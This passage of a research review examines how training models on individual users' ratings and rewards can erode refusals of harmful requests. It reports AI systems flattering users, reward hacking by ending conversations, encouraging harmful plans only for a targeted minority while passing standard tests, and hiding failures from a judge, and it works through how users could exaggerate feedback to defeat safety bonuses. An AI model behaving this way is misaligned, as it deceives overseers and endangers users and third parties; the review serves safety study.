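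Nahar and colleagues tested whether one personality trait, the need for cognitive closure (a preference for definite answers over uncertainty), affects how people rate refusals. The trait made practically no difference to the gap in satisfaction between answers and refusals, which was 1.96 points for people low on the trait, 1.94 for people in the middle and 1.93 for people high on it. People high on the trait did give lower overall ratings to systems that refused. The similar gaps rule out one explanation of why people might differ in how much they dislike refusals, but they don't show that everyone dislikes them equally.

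Measuring how much one person minds refusals takes many reactions from that person. Zheng and colleagues' participants saw each kind of refusal only once. WildChat identifies repeat users by a scrambled version of their internet address, but the GPT-3.5-turbo group had 10,130 users and about 30,000 risky conversations, or roughly three each. A minority of heavy users might supply enough data, but they are probably not typical.

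People may also stop making requests they expect a model to refuse. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses Arena votes to model how refusal policies affect companies' market shares, and it treats making a risky request as a choice in itself. Requests that people never make are missing from both the votes and the logs.

### Training on heart reactions

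The most direct evidence on how training on user ratings affects refusals comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that users can add to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. They trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one, so they raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10% to give the model enough examples to learn from.

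They found that P[Love] "sometimes penalizes valid refusals". A reply without a heart counts as a 0, the same score as a reply the user hated. A refusal can therefore score badly even if nobody objects to it, because people hardly ever put a heart on one.

Han and colleagues used a small safety classifier to filter out the examples that taught P[Love] to work against safety, but saw only marginal improvement. This makes sense if the main problem is the lack of hearts on refusals, because removing bad examples doesn't add hearts to good refusals. They left most of the data unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward to protect refusals during training.

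They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three, and varied only the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
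| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose 28%, from about 100 per 100,000 replies to about 128. The models became more cheerful, and the aggressive version also learned to end conversations unnecessarily, because people often put a heart on a goodbye. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend.

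Training on hearts seems to have reduced safety even with a separate safety reward in place. Han and colleagues report that safety fell by a similar amount in both heart-trained versions, which doesn't support the claim in their introduction that the trained models maintained helpfulness and safety. They give no figure for the fall in the text, and they measured it with a reward model's scores instead of counting how many harmful requests the model fulfilled, so the result can't be converted into a number of lost refusals.

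Two features of the design may have contributed. Adding a third reward without reducing the other two cut safety's share of the total weight from 30% in the baseline to 23% (0.3 out of 1.3) in the aggressive version. The three rewards also applied to different prompts. The safety reward scored replies to a special set of adversarial requests, while P[Love] scored replies to requests from real users. If a real user's request was harmful, nothing in the described setup would have lowered the score of a harmful reply that seemed likely to get a heart.

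Multiplying each reply's heart score by a safety score would close this gap. OpenAI does the same with helpfulness scores in its safe-completion training. Han and colleagues suggest a similar fix for the goodbye problem, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. The same condition could apply to safety, though they don't report trying it with either score.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

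OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

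The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI partly blames this signal, along with changes to memory and to how the model used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This is the same kind of dilution as in Meta's runs, although OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights. It also hasn't published a test of the thumbs ratings alone, so its account of their role is an informed judgement by the people who built the system.

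OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. Its evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it went by the users' response and launched the update.

None of this shows that the model refused less. OpenAI doesn't mention any change in refusals, and its safety tests, which focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, didn't stop the release. The case is good evidence that thumbs ratings can push a model towards agreement, and that tests with users won't catch a fault that users enjoy. It is a guess that the same pressure would reduce refusals, though a reasonable one given how people rate them. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failure, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much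 on short-term feedback and promised remedies that included more personalization features.

### Harm aimed at a few users

An older experiment shows how training on everyone's ratings can still produce behaviour fitted to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a Llama model with 8 billion weights that already had safety training and trained it on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the users described a problem to a chatbot acting as a therapist, and many wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, steal or hurt someone.

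When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds of training to encourage them, and sometimes advised them on how to do what it was encouraging. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users reward this behaviour. The model learned to recognize these users from their character descriptions and encouraged only them, while it still gave everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible.

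Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language didn't detect the change. When 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained model scored the same as the original because nothing in the tests resembled those users. A provider can find such behaviour only by testing with the cues that trigger it, which the provider may not know.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores, making it look safer than it was. The second was to have GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often helped. But in a setting where the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that didn't work, the filter led the model to learn to talk people out of booking instead of lying that it had made the booking. The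 judge was less likely to notice this.

Most of this evidence concerns manipulation and flattery. The therapy setting is the most relevant to refusals, because the original model mostly discouraged harmful plans and the trained one helped with some of them. Williams and colleagues didn't test the trained model on a standard set of harmful requests, so we don't know whether it would also have explained how to make a bomb. They simulated the users and assumed that 2% would reward harm. Real users might also deliberately give misleading ratings to change the model, which Williams and colleagues mention but didn't simulate.

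In a footnote, they expect these effects to get worse if each user has a separate adapter. A shared model has to learn some cue that identifies the 2% of users it treats differently, and the other 98% still reward it for behaving well. An adapter trained on one person's ratings needs no such cue, and no one else's ratings would counteract that person's.

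## What would a reward model trained on one person teach a model about refusing?

A reward model fitted to one person could teach a model to refuse less, even if that person only objected to unnecessary refusals. Mathematically, even a fairly mild preference could be enough. Whether this happens in practice is unknown, because no published experiment seems to have trained or steered a model with individual users' rewards and then counted the harmful requests it refuses.

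### Fitting a reward to one person

Training a reward model from scratch usually takes thousands of comparisons, and few users would sit through that many. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, get by with ten or twenty. Their method, PReF, assumes that everyone's tastes are mixtures of the same few ingredients:

r_u(x, y) = λ_u · φ(x, y)

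Here x is a request and y is a reply. A shared neural network, φ, gives each reply a short list of scores called features, and λ_u lists the weight user u gives each feature. The reward is the sum of each feature times its weight. If the features were informality and length, a user with weights of 2 and −1 would like informal replies and dislike long ones.

The features are learned from people's choices rather than picked by developers. Developers record many people's choices between the same pairs of replies in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each pair. Training then looks for the features and weights that best reproduce the table under the Bradley-Terry formula. GPT-4's labels for the features that PReF found included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

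For a new user, PReF keeps the features fixed and fits only that user's weights on them. The user compares pairs of replies, chosen because their outcomes are the hardest to predict, and 15 pairs chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. PReF then steers the model towards replies that score higher on the user's reward, without changing the model's own weights, though a provider could also use the reward for training.

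Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers. For each of 30 prompts, a volunteer chose between two replies. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one reply came from GPT-4o and the other was a personalized version of it. The volunteers preferred the personalized version 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%.

They also used PRISM, a collection of conversations and preferences from about 1,500 people around the world, filling in most of the choices with a language model. After five answers from a user, PReF's replies beat unpersonalized ones 77% of the time, and after ten answers, 80%. Putting the instructions that participants had written for themselves in the prompt won only 62% of the time. (Text has its own risks. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, assistants that stored harmless memories of their users complied with more harmful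 requests in most categories, especially if the memories were detailed.)

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues independently arrived at the same formula in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025). They invented users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a reply, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Given ten choices by a new user, their model correctly predicted 70.5% of that user's other choices, compared with 62.6% for a pooled reward model.

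Real people are harder to predict. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only two features. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns starting weights that work well for many different people after one small adjustment. Training emphasizes the people whose choices the model predicts worst. The researchers tested the method on PRISM and on choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

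| Method and data | People tested | Choices used per person | Personal reward | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 500 invented | 10 | 70.5% | 62.6% |
| Cai and colleagues, PRISM | 1,287 real | from about 3 conversations | 64.9% | 64.4% |
| Cai and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 40 real | 50 or 100 | 68.8% | 67.8% |

Meta Reward Modeling reached 65.3% and 69.6% when built on a newer reward model, but the pooled model in the table didn't have that advantage. On PRISM, it predicted only about 38% of choices correctly for the worst-served tenth of users, which is worse than guessing. Some of that is chance, because with so few test choices per person, some people will always look unpredictable.

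Personal reward models should have room to improve on pooled ones. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the reply that suits a particular person. The general-purpose InternLM2-7B reward model did so 66% to 75% of the time, depending on the topic, and a larger model from the same family did worse on all three topics. But for real people, personal rewards have so far been only about one percentage point more accurate than pooled ones. A provider that trained on personal rewards would be relying on a rough guess about each user's preferences, including how they feel about refusals.

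### From needless caveats to justified refusals

Suppose one of the shared features measures caution, with high values for refusals and lectures and low values for direct answers. The woman from the allotment society asks how to kill a frozen program, and one of the two replies is a refusal. Later she asks about slug pellets, and one reply opens with three paragraphs of warnings. She picks the direct reply both times, so fitting her weights to these choices gives her a negative weight on caution.

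She has never voted on a request to read someone else's text messages. But refusing that request also scores high on caution, so her reward model penalizes it just as much. Training on her complaints about over-refusal, which the provider would probably agree with, therefore also discourages refusals the provider wants.

This wouldn't happen if there were separate features for refusing harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, because her votes would change only the weight on the first. Training favors separate features only if the data contains both kinds of refusal and people's views on one don't simply follow their views on the other. Barreto and colleagues' results show that the features depend heavily on disagreement between raters. When they learned features without telling the raters apart and then fitted weights to each new user, accuracy was 62.9%, practically the same as with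 no personalization.

The published experiments did little to train the features to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Shenfeld and colleagues' invented users had tastes such as a preference for short replies, and a choice between two summaries of a Reddit post doesn't show what someone thinks about refusals. PRISM contains more real disagreement, but Meta Reward Modeling uses only two features to represent all of it, and Cai and colleagues found that adding more didn't noticeably improve accuracy. A provider that chose the number of features by accuracy alone might therefore never add one that protects justified refusals.

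However, the network that computes a feature takes the request as input as well as the reply, and it usually starts from a model that has already learned a good deal about harm. A single feature could therefore be high for needless refusals and low for justified ones. Some evidence suggests that models can learn such distinctions. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a model was rewarded for fulfilling harmful requests in one form and penalized for fulfilling them in plain form, and it learned to comply mainly with requests in the rewarded form. But that training showed the model both when to comply and when not to, while feedback from a user who never sees a harmful request shows only when to comply.

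A reward model can learn to penalize justified refusals if its training data labels them as negative. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on real conversations, with a data-preparation step that keeps valid refusals from counting as negative feedback. Without that step, the reward model became biased against refusals. This doesn't prove that a reward model trained on a user's dislike of needless refusals would also penalize justified ones, because the negative labels here were on the valid refusals themselves.

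If a reward model has a separate feature for justified refusals, the feature's weight for a user who has never voted on one depends on the method. PReF pulls weights towards zero unless the user's choices provide evidence for another value, so the feature would not affect the reward, and whether the model refused would depend on the base model's existing behaviour. Meta Reward Modeling starts from weights learned from many people, so the user's weight would be close to a typical one. Zero may be safer, since people on average rate refusals badly.

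### How far one person's taste could move the model

Reinforcement learning usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the base model:

average of r_u(x, y) − β × KL(π_u, π_0)

Here π_0 gives the base model's probability for each reply and π_u gives the personal model's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities has moved from the first, and β is the price of moving. Setting the derivative to zero for each reply, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives the standard optimum:

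π_u(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) × exp(r_u(x, y)/β)

Each reply's original probability grows or shrinks exponentially with its reward. If there are only two possible replies, a refusal and a harmful answer, and the user's reward favours the answer by g points, then

new odds of refusing = old odds × e^(−g/β)

Suppose a base model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, which is odds of 99 to 1. If this user's reward is 7β higher for complying than for refusing, the odds of refusal fall to 99 × e^(−7), or about 0.09 to 1. The personal model then refuses about 8% of the time.

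Suppose this user is one of ten, and the other nine favour refusing by 2β. A simplified pooled reward is the average of all ten, which favours refusing by (9 × 2 − 7)/10 = 1.1β. The odds rise to 99 × e^(1.1), or about 297 to 1, and everyone gets a model that refuses about 99.7% of the time. With ten personal models, the average refusal rate would be 91%, even though this user's model would refuse only 8% of the time.

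Both examples use invented tastes. The pooled one also simplifies how a reward model learns by averaging people's rewards, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula is fitted to their choices. With β at 0.1, fitting the formula to all ten people's choices would favour refusing by 1.12β, only slightly more than the 1.1β from averaging.

The assumption about the other nine users matters more. Given how people rate refusals, it may be optimistic to assume that nine out of ten users favour them. Suppose instead that the nine favour complying by 1β. The pooled reward then favours complying by 1.6β, and the shared model refuses 95% of the time. Models trained on each of the nine alone would refuse 97% of the time, so pooling would make refusals slightly less reliable for them. It would still greatly reduce the influence of the tenth user.

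A preference of 7β can be mild. With β at 0.1, it is 0.7 points of reward, and someone with that preference would choose the complying reply only 67% of the time. A user who is indifferent to refusals could appear to have a preference that large by chance. If they chose between a refusal and an answer ten times, they would have a 17% chance of picking the answer at least seven times. Seven out of ten implies a preference of 0.85 points before any correction for the small sample, which is enough to reduce the refusal rate to about 2%. PReF's pull towards zero would shrink this estimate by an amount that depends on its setting.

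The formula describes the model that training would eventually produce if it included harmful requests. A provider that trained a model only on a user's everyday requests would never apply the reward to a bomb-making question, so any loss of refusals would have to carry over from harmless requests, as it did in some of the fine-tuning experiments. Steering, by contrast, applies the user's reward to every request as it arrives, including harmful ones.

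One way to steer a model is best-of-n, in which the base model writes several replies and the reward model selects one. Barreto and colleagues argue that this makes the base model a safeguard, because the reward model can only select from replies the base model wrote. This protection weakens as the number of replies grows. If the base model complies 1% of the time and writes 40 replies, the most that Barreto and colleagues used, the chance that at least one complies is 33%. A reward model that always scored compliance above refusal would therefore cut the refusal rate from 99% to 67%, or to 90% with ten replies.

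### The nearest measurements

*When Personalization Meets Reality* comes closest to testing any of this. It took a reward model already trained in safety and reasoning and trained it further on one user's choices at a time. It then tested the model on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model ranks the better of two replies higher. Scores for safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% after training on two of the datasets and stayed about the same after training on the third, the Reddit summaries.

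The losses occurred in the two datasets that required the most personalization, P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM. Users disagreed about all or most of the pairs in those datasets, but only about half of the Reddit pairs. The users in the two affected datasets were artificial, and the eight in Personal-LLM were existing reward models.

P-SOUPS is the more informative case because its users differ in the expertise, informativeness and style they want in replies, none of which concerns refusals. The fall in safety therefore looks more like forgetting, in which training on a new task damages what the model learned before, than a result of users preferring replies that don't refuse. PReF and similar methods should avoid most of this forgetting, since they keep the shared features fixed and fit only a few weights for each person. They could still give justified refusals the wrong weight, but that is a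 separate failure, and the published figures are mainly evidence of forgetting.

Cai and colleagues tested only how well their rewards predict choices. They acknowledge that they didn't use the rewards to train a model or generate text. They warn that personal alignment should stay within broader social norms and safety constraints, which Meta Reward Modeling does not explicitly enforce. They expect reward hacking to be worse with personal rewards, because a reward learned from a few narrow choices is more likely to be wrong in ways a model can exploit. They are also concerned that a reward model trained only on someone's past feedback may "amplify preference extremes", as with the indifferent user who happens to pick seven answers out of ten.

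### Would a limit on drift help?

Raising β keeps the personal model closer to the base model, but it also weakens the effect of all the user's preferences. The table gives another invented example, in which the user's reward favours complying over refusing by 0.7 points and a chatty style over a formal one by the same amount. The base model refuses 99% of the time and is chatty half the time.

| β | Refuses the harmful request | Replies in the chatty style |
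|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 97% |
| 0.35 | 93% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 73% |

A moderate limit preserves most refusals while still giving the user most of the chattiness, because the base model strongly favours refusing and is neutral about style. But the refusal rate still falls from 99% to 93%, so the personal model would fulfil seven times as many harmful requests as the base model. The drop would be much larger for borderline requests. If the base model refused one 80% of the time, the personal model at β = 0.35 would refuse it only 35% of the time.

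*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes the same trade-off in ordinary fine-tuning. Weak limits fail to preserve safety when the training data is hostile, and strong ones stop the model from learning its task. A provider also has to decide which requests to measure drift on. If it compares the two models only on the user's own requests, it could miss a large change in how the personal model answers harmful ones. Adding a standard set of harmful requests to the comparison would address this with little extra effort.

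### A safety reward that the user can't change

Cai and colleagues suggest adding safety constraints when learning the shared starting point, or combining each personal reward with a shared safety model that blocks unsafe replies. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can add their own features for agreed standards such as safety. But the weight on such a feature has to be the same for everyone. If the provider fitted it to each user's choices like the other weights, a user who kept voting against refusals could drive it to zero or below. LoRe, a similar method that Barreto and colleagues discuss, requires every user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1, so a user could ignore a safety feature but not reverse it.

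The simplest version adds a fixed bonus for safe replies to the personal reward. For the user who chose the complying reply 67% of the time, the personal reward is 0.7 points higher for complying, so a bonus of 0.7 cancels the difference and returns the refusal rate to 99%. For someone who chose the complying reply 77% of the time, the difference would be 1.2 points. With β at 0.1 and the same bonus, that person's model would refuse only 40% of the time. A fixed bonus preserves refusals only up to a certain strength of preference for complying, so the provider has to make the bonus large or cap the personal reward. Meta's training on heart reactions also added a safety reward to the other rewards, and safety still fell.

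Multiplying the personal reward by a safety score, as Yuan and colleagues do with helpfulness, avoids this problem, but the provider would first have to rescale the personal scores to run from 0 to 1. Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, so a harmful answer with a safety score of 0 could still get a higher reward than a refusal. If the refusal scored −2 and the harmful answer scored 1, multiplying would lower the answer's reward only to 0. With personal scores between 0 and 1, the harmful answer could never get a higher reward than a refusal, even if the user hated refusals. The user's taste could still influence how the model refuses.

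A hard constraint goes further and forbids any reply that a safety filter flags. How well it works depends on the filter's mistakes and on whether the provider applies it during or after training. Suppose the filter misses 5% of harmful answers, and the user again favours complying by 7β. If the provider forbids flagged replies during training, the model shifts towards the harmful answers that the filter misses. In the same two-reply calculation, it would comply 36% of the time. If the provider instead trains the model without the filter and replaces flagged replies with a refusal afterwards, only about 5% of harmful requests get an answer, because the model hasn't learned to favour answers that the filter misses.

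The best experimental support for a shared safety score comes from fine-tuning on text. In *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026), a language model classifies each request as safe or unsafe and then scores the reply, with strict penalties for harmful content. As the share of unsafe examples mixed into Alpaca grew, a 1-billion-weight Llama trained with this score stayed much safer than one trained with a competing method and still did the task well. With no unsafe examples, the method was only about as good as strong alternatives. None of these tests used a reward fitted to one person, so they don't show whether the score would keep a model safe when its user dislikes refusals.

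Safety rewards can also cause over-refusal. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) reports on training that adds rule-based safety scores to a helpfulness reward. Changing the balance between requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer produced a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Using a larger model to apply the rules reduced over-refusal while safety stayed about the same. That would be especially useful for personal models, because over-refusals are what prompt users to vote against caution. A poorly designed safety reward would lead to more of these votes, and if the fitting doesn't separate over-refusals from warranted refusals, each vote would also count against the refusals the safety reward is meant to protect.

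## Can users deliberately train their own model to stop refusing?

The refusal losses described so far were mostly accidents, but a user could also cause one on purpose. Experiments show that fine-tuning on openly harmful data can remove most of a model's refusals, and the user of a personal model supplies most of the data it learns from. There is much less evidence about whether a user could remove refusals using only the ordinary controls of a consumer app, such as rating buttons.

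A user who deliberately trains their own model to stop refusing gets the result they wanted, so they are not going to complain. Other tampering with training data usually has a victim who would want to know about it, such as a company whose model now misbehaves. The user's model may harm other people, for example by explaining how to read their text messages, but they are unlikely to find out that a model was involved.

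The provider can't easily tell from a user's feedback why they dislike a reply. A nurse who is tired of overdose warnings and a person planning a poisoning might downvote the same replies. A provider that wants to keep certain refusals therefore has to protect them regardless of why a user dislikes them.

### What the user controls

A user can influence training by rating replies, correcting them, uploading text, and deciding which conversations the provider keeps. The comparison below follows from how the training methods work, not from measurements.

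| What the user supplies | Influence on a personal model | Influence on a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Large, even with ten or twenty choices | Tiny, one person's votes among many |
| Corrected replies | Large, since the user writes the text to imitate | Small, unless many people make the same correction |
| Uploaded writing | Large, since it can be nearly all of the training text | None if the provider uses it only for that user's adapter |
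| Choice of conversations to keep | Moderate, since it changes the mix but adds nothing new | Tiny |

Ratings can only favour replies the model already writes. If it refuses a certain request every time, the user never sees a compliant reply to reward, and any change has to carry over from ratings on other requests. Corrections don't have this limit, because the user can write the compliant reply.

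A single user has more influence over a personal model than a shared one, especially through ratings. Meta's reward model for heart reactions was trained on a million replies, so a user who had received ten of them would account for 0.001% of the data. PReF fits a reward to one person, and ten choices can be all the data it has on that person's tastes.

A shared model doesn't always dilute a minority's wishes, however. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to encourage harmful plans only for the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. If a provider merges users' personal adapters, as MTA does, a user who deliberately weakens refusals in their own adapter could also weaken them for strangers.

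### Does it pay to mislead your own assistant?

A user who dislikes refusals can vote against them honestly, but might gain more by exaggerating that dislike. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study a version of this question in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, which examines whether people can gain by giving false information to software that acts for them.

In their setting, several users each have a program that plays the same game repeatedly against the other users' programs, such as bidding for advertising slots. Each user tells the program something private, such as a cost. The program then learns from experience, and in the long run does about as well as it would have done by sticking to the best single action. User i's payoff is an average over T rounds:

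U_i = (1/T) × Σ u_i(s_i, a_t)

Here a_t is the set of actions that all the programs take in round t, and s_i is the user's true information. Users' reports affect the actions, but how much those actions are worth to each user depends on that user's true information. Kolumbus and Nisan call a game manipulation-free if nobody can gain by misreporting while everyone else reports honestly.

Kolumbus and Nisan show that honesty is often not a user's best strategy, even though the program optimizes for whatever its user reports. In one example, two firms make the same product at a cost of 0.5 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus their total output.

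| What happens | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report the true cost | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.0278 |
| Firm 1 reports 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.0313 |
| Firm 1 makes as much, but firm 2 doesn't react | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.0208 |
| Both report 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.0200 |

If firm 1 understates its cost, its program produces too much. Firm 2's program learns to produce less in response, and firm 1 gains more from that than it loses by overproducing. The third row, an extra calculation from the same price and cost figures, shows that the lie loses money if firm 2 doesn't react. When both firms choose their best lies, both end up worse off than if they had been honest.

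The more general result is that a player who has an action that is best whatever the other does can still gain by misreporting, if committing to a different action would draw a better response from the other program. The proof requires a wide enough range of possible reports. In a third class of games, each user has a reason to lie, but if both lie, their payoffs are the same as if both had been honest.

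Most assistants don't fit this setting, because a chatbot that helps with a letter isn't competing against other chatbots that adapt to it. When no other chatbots are adapting, users get the best results by telling the truth to a program that optimizes exactly what they report. The theory therefore gives them no reason to lie about how much they dislike refusals. It would apply more directly to assistants that repeatedly bargain with each other, but their users would lie about prices rather than refusals.

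The theory also assumes that programs serve only their users. An assistant also follows its provider's rules, and this difference matters more for refusals. If the provider resists a user's wishes by a fixed amount, the user can get more of what they want by exaggerating. In the earlier example with a fixed safety bonus, a user who preferred the harmful answer by 0.7 points and voted honestly still got a model that refused 99% of the time. If the same user votes as though the preference were 2 points, choosing the harmful answer 88% of the time, the trained model almost never refuses.

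Users would gain nothing by exaggerating if the provider capped the personal reward at the size of the bonus, or multiplied a rescaled reward by a safety score. The provider then wouldn't have to work out which users are lying.

### What providers allow

Providers' published fine-tuning rules are mostly for developers who upload training files, and don't cover people who rate responses in an app.

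OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a test of each model after training, covering 13 categories that include hate, violence, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many replies in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible. The same standard applies whether the customer weakened refusals deliberately or by accident.

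Microsoft also checks the training data. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the training job fails. If the job succeeds, Microsoft tests the finished model for harmful replies before the customer can deploy it. Research on fine-tuning services, including *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), has found that screening training data for openly harmful examples is not enough.

Providers can also mix their own safety examples into a customer's training data. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, assume that a provider can't know in advance whether that data is harmful. In one comparison, where a tenth of the customer's examples were harmful, the trained model had a harm score of 48.1 when 1,000 safety examples came before the customer's data and 2.0 when the same number were mixed in. With mixing, the score rose as the harmful share grew,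 reaching 15.7 when half of the customer's examples were harmful. A provider could use this approach in every update to a personal model, though Ham and colleagues tested it on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics, not on one person's writing.

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, developers can also attach a stable identifier to the requests of each person using their product, and OpenAI can block that person after a clear violation. It may currently do this for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. Such monitoring could catch someone who had weakened a model and then tried to use it, but only if the request passed through the provider's servers.

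These checks sometimes stop harmless projects. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that a model for planning data analysis failed the safety test after training on a dataset that had passed before. A reply says that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. Another customer, in *Fine-tuning blocked*, complains that OpenAI rejected clean data as unsafe. Both accounts are anecdotes, but a stricter test for personal models would probably produce more complaints like these.

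OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organizations on May 7, 2026, and according to its *Deprecations* page, remaining customers will be unable to start new training from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. Other fine-tuning services remain. Microsoft extended training on the older GPT-4o until at least September 2026, and Tessl, which makes AI coding tools, reports that businesses can still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services.

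### Do people actually try this?

Some people have a motive to train away refusals. In *Advanced spelling/grammar check with fine-tuned gpt models*, another forum thread, the developer of a writing app asks whether fine-tuning could get around some of a model's limits. The developer wants to keep users from producing extremist propaganda without hampering authors who are "just cussing or writing a sex scene". Someone warns in reply that OpenAI's terms of service still apply to a fine-tuned model and that breaking them can lead to suspension. The thread doesn't show that the developer went ahead.

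*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) cites reports of people who had formed attachments to companion chatbots and tried to coax them past the platforms' rules on sexual content. It also mentions GPT-4chan, a model that someone trained to produce extremely toxic language. Neither is a confirmed case of a user training a hosted personal model to stop refusing, because the chatbot users tried persuasion and GPT-4chan wasn't a personal assistant.

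### Should adults be able to set their own limits?

The case for letting users train their model to stop refusing is fairly strong when they want a sex scene for their own novel. The scene harms nobody else, and a provider's default is only one view of what is acceptable. Kirk and colleagues list autonomy among the benefits of personalization, because people can fit a model to their own values instead of accepting limits set by others. They also point out that those limits often came from fewer than a hundred paid raters, most of them in the United States.

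Another argument for user choice is that anyone who downloads an open chat model can retrain it or suppress its refusal direction without asking permission. On this view, strict rules for hosted models mainly inconvenience honest users.

But this argument assumes that an open model would be just as useful for the harmful task. If a hosted model is more capable, weakening its refusals gives a malicious user more help than an open model could. Pressing a button also takes less skill than modifying a downloaded model. In a policy brief, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argues that letting customers fine-tune closed models brings their risks closer to those of open models. However, a provider can still cut off access to a hosted model, which it can't do once a model has been downloaded.

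The more serious objection is that users can consent only to their own risks. An adult can choose to see offensive text, but can't agree to surveillance or fraud on behalf of its victims. Self-harm is a harder case, because the danger is mainly to the user, but someone who trains away a model's caution while they are well may need it during a later crisis. Other people in the household, including children, might also use the same assistant.

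The user's autonomy also justifies a narrower change than ordinary personal training is likely to make. The novelist wants explicit scenes and has no interest in help with fraud, but her votes against refusals could make the model less likely to refuse either. Respecting her choice would therefore require a way to relax one kind of refusal without affecting the others.

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of rules to settle who decides:

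- The company that supplies the model must block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material and threats of violence.
- That company, or one that builds a product on the model, can add its own restrictions and requirements.
- Users can set their preferences within those limits.

No lower tier can override a higher one, so if the model's supplier forbids bomb-making advice, no user can personalize the model to give it. This division of authority seems sensible, and the novelist can still have her scenes unless a company forbids them.

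A supplier's restrictions are much harder to enforce in a personal model, because training on the user's preferences can weaken them even if no one has permission to change them. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement will be imperfect and that systems that keep adapting to each user are hard to oversee. They also leave open which harms, beyond those already illegal, belong in the top tier of restrictions.

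### Relaxing refusals openly

Two proposals from 2026 would let someone other than the user switch off chosen refusals. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) is meant for professionals, such as a vaccine researcher who asks about a dangerous virus. The provider verifies that the person is entitled to an exception, then loads an adapter for that subject. The adapter stays on the provider's servers, and the user can only send requests to the adapted model.

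Each adapter has to raise compliance in one subject and leave other behaviour unchanged. To choose the change they want the adapter to make, Tan and colleagues score the candidates with this formula:

control score = α × P_A − (1 − α) × P_D

P_A is the probability that the model does not refuse requests in the authorized subject, P_D is the same probability for requests that should stay forbidden, and α sets the balance between them. The method also penalizes changes in how the model answers harmless requests. Training includes forbidden requests that the model is especially likely to fail to refuse.

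Providers can add adapters together for people with several permissions, so ten adapters are enough to cover all 1,024 combinations of ten subjects. The method can also make a model stricter. For a fictional publisher that wanted to avoid topics such as pork and alcohol, the rate of correct refusals rose from 34.5% to 86.2%.

The table shows how often a Llama model with 8 billion weights refused expert questions in three sensitive subjects and a set of general harmful requests.

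| Authorized subject | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
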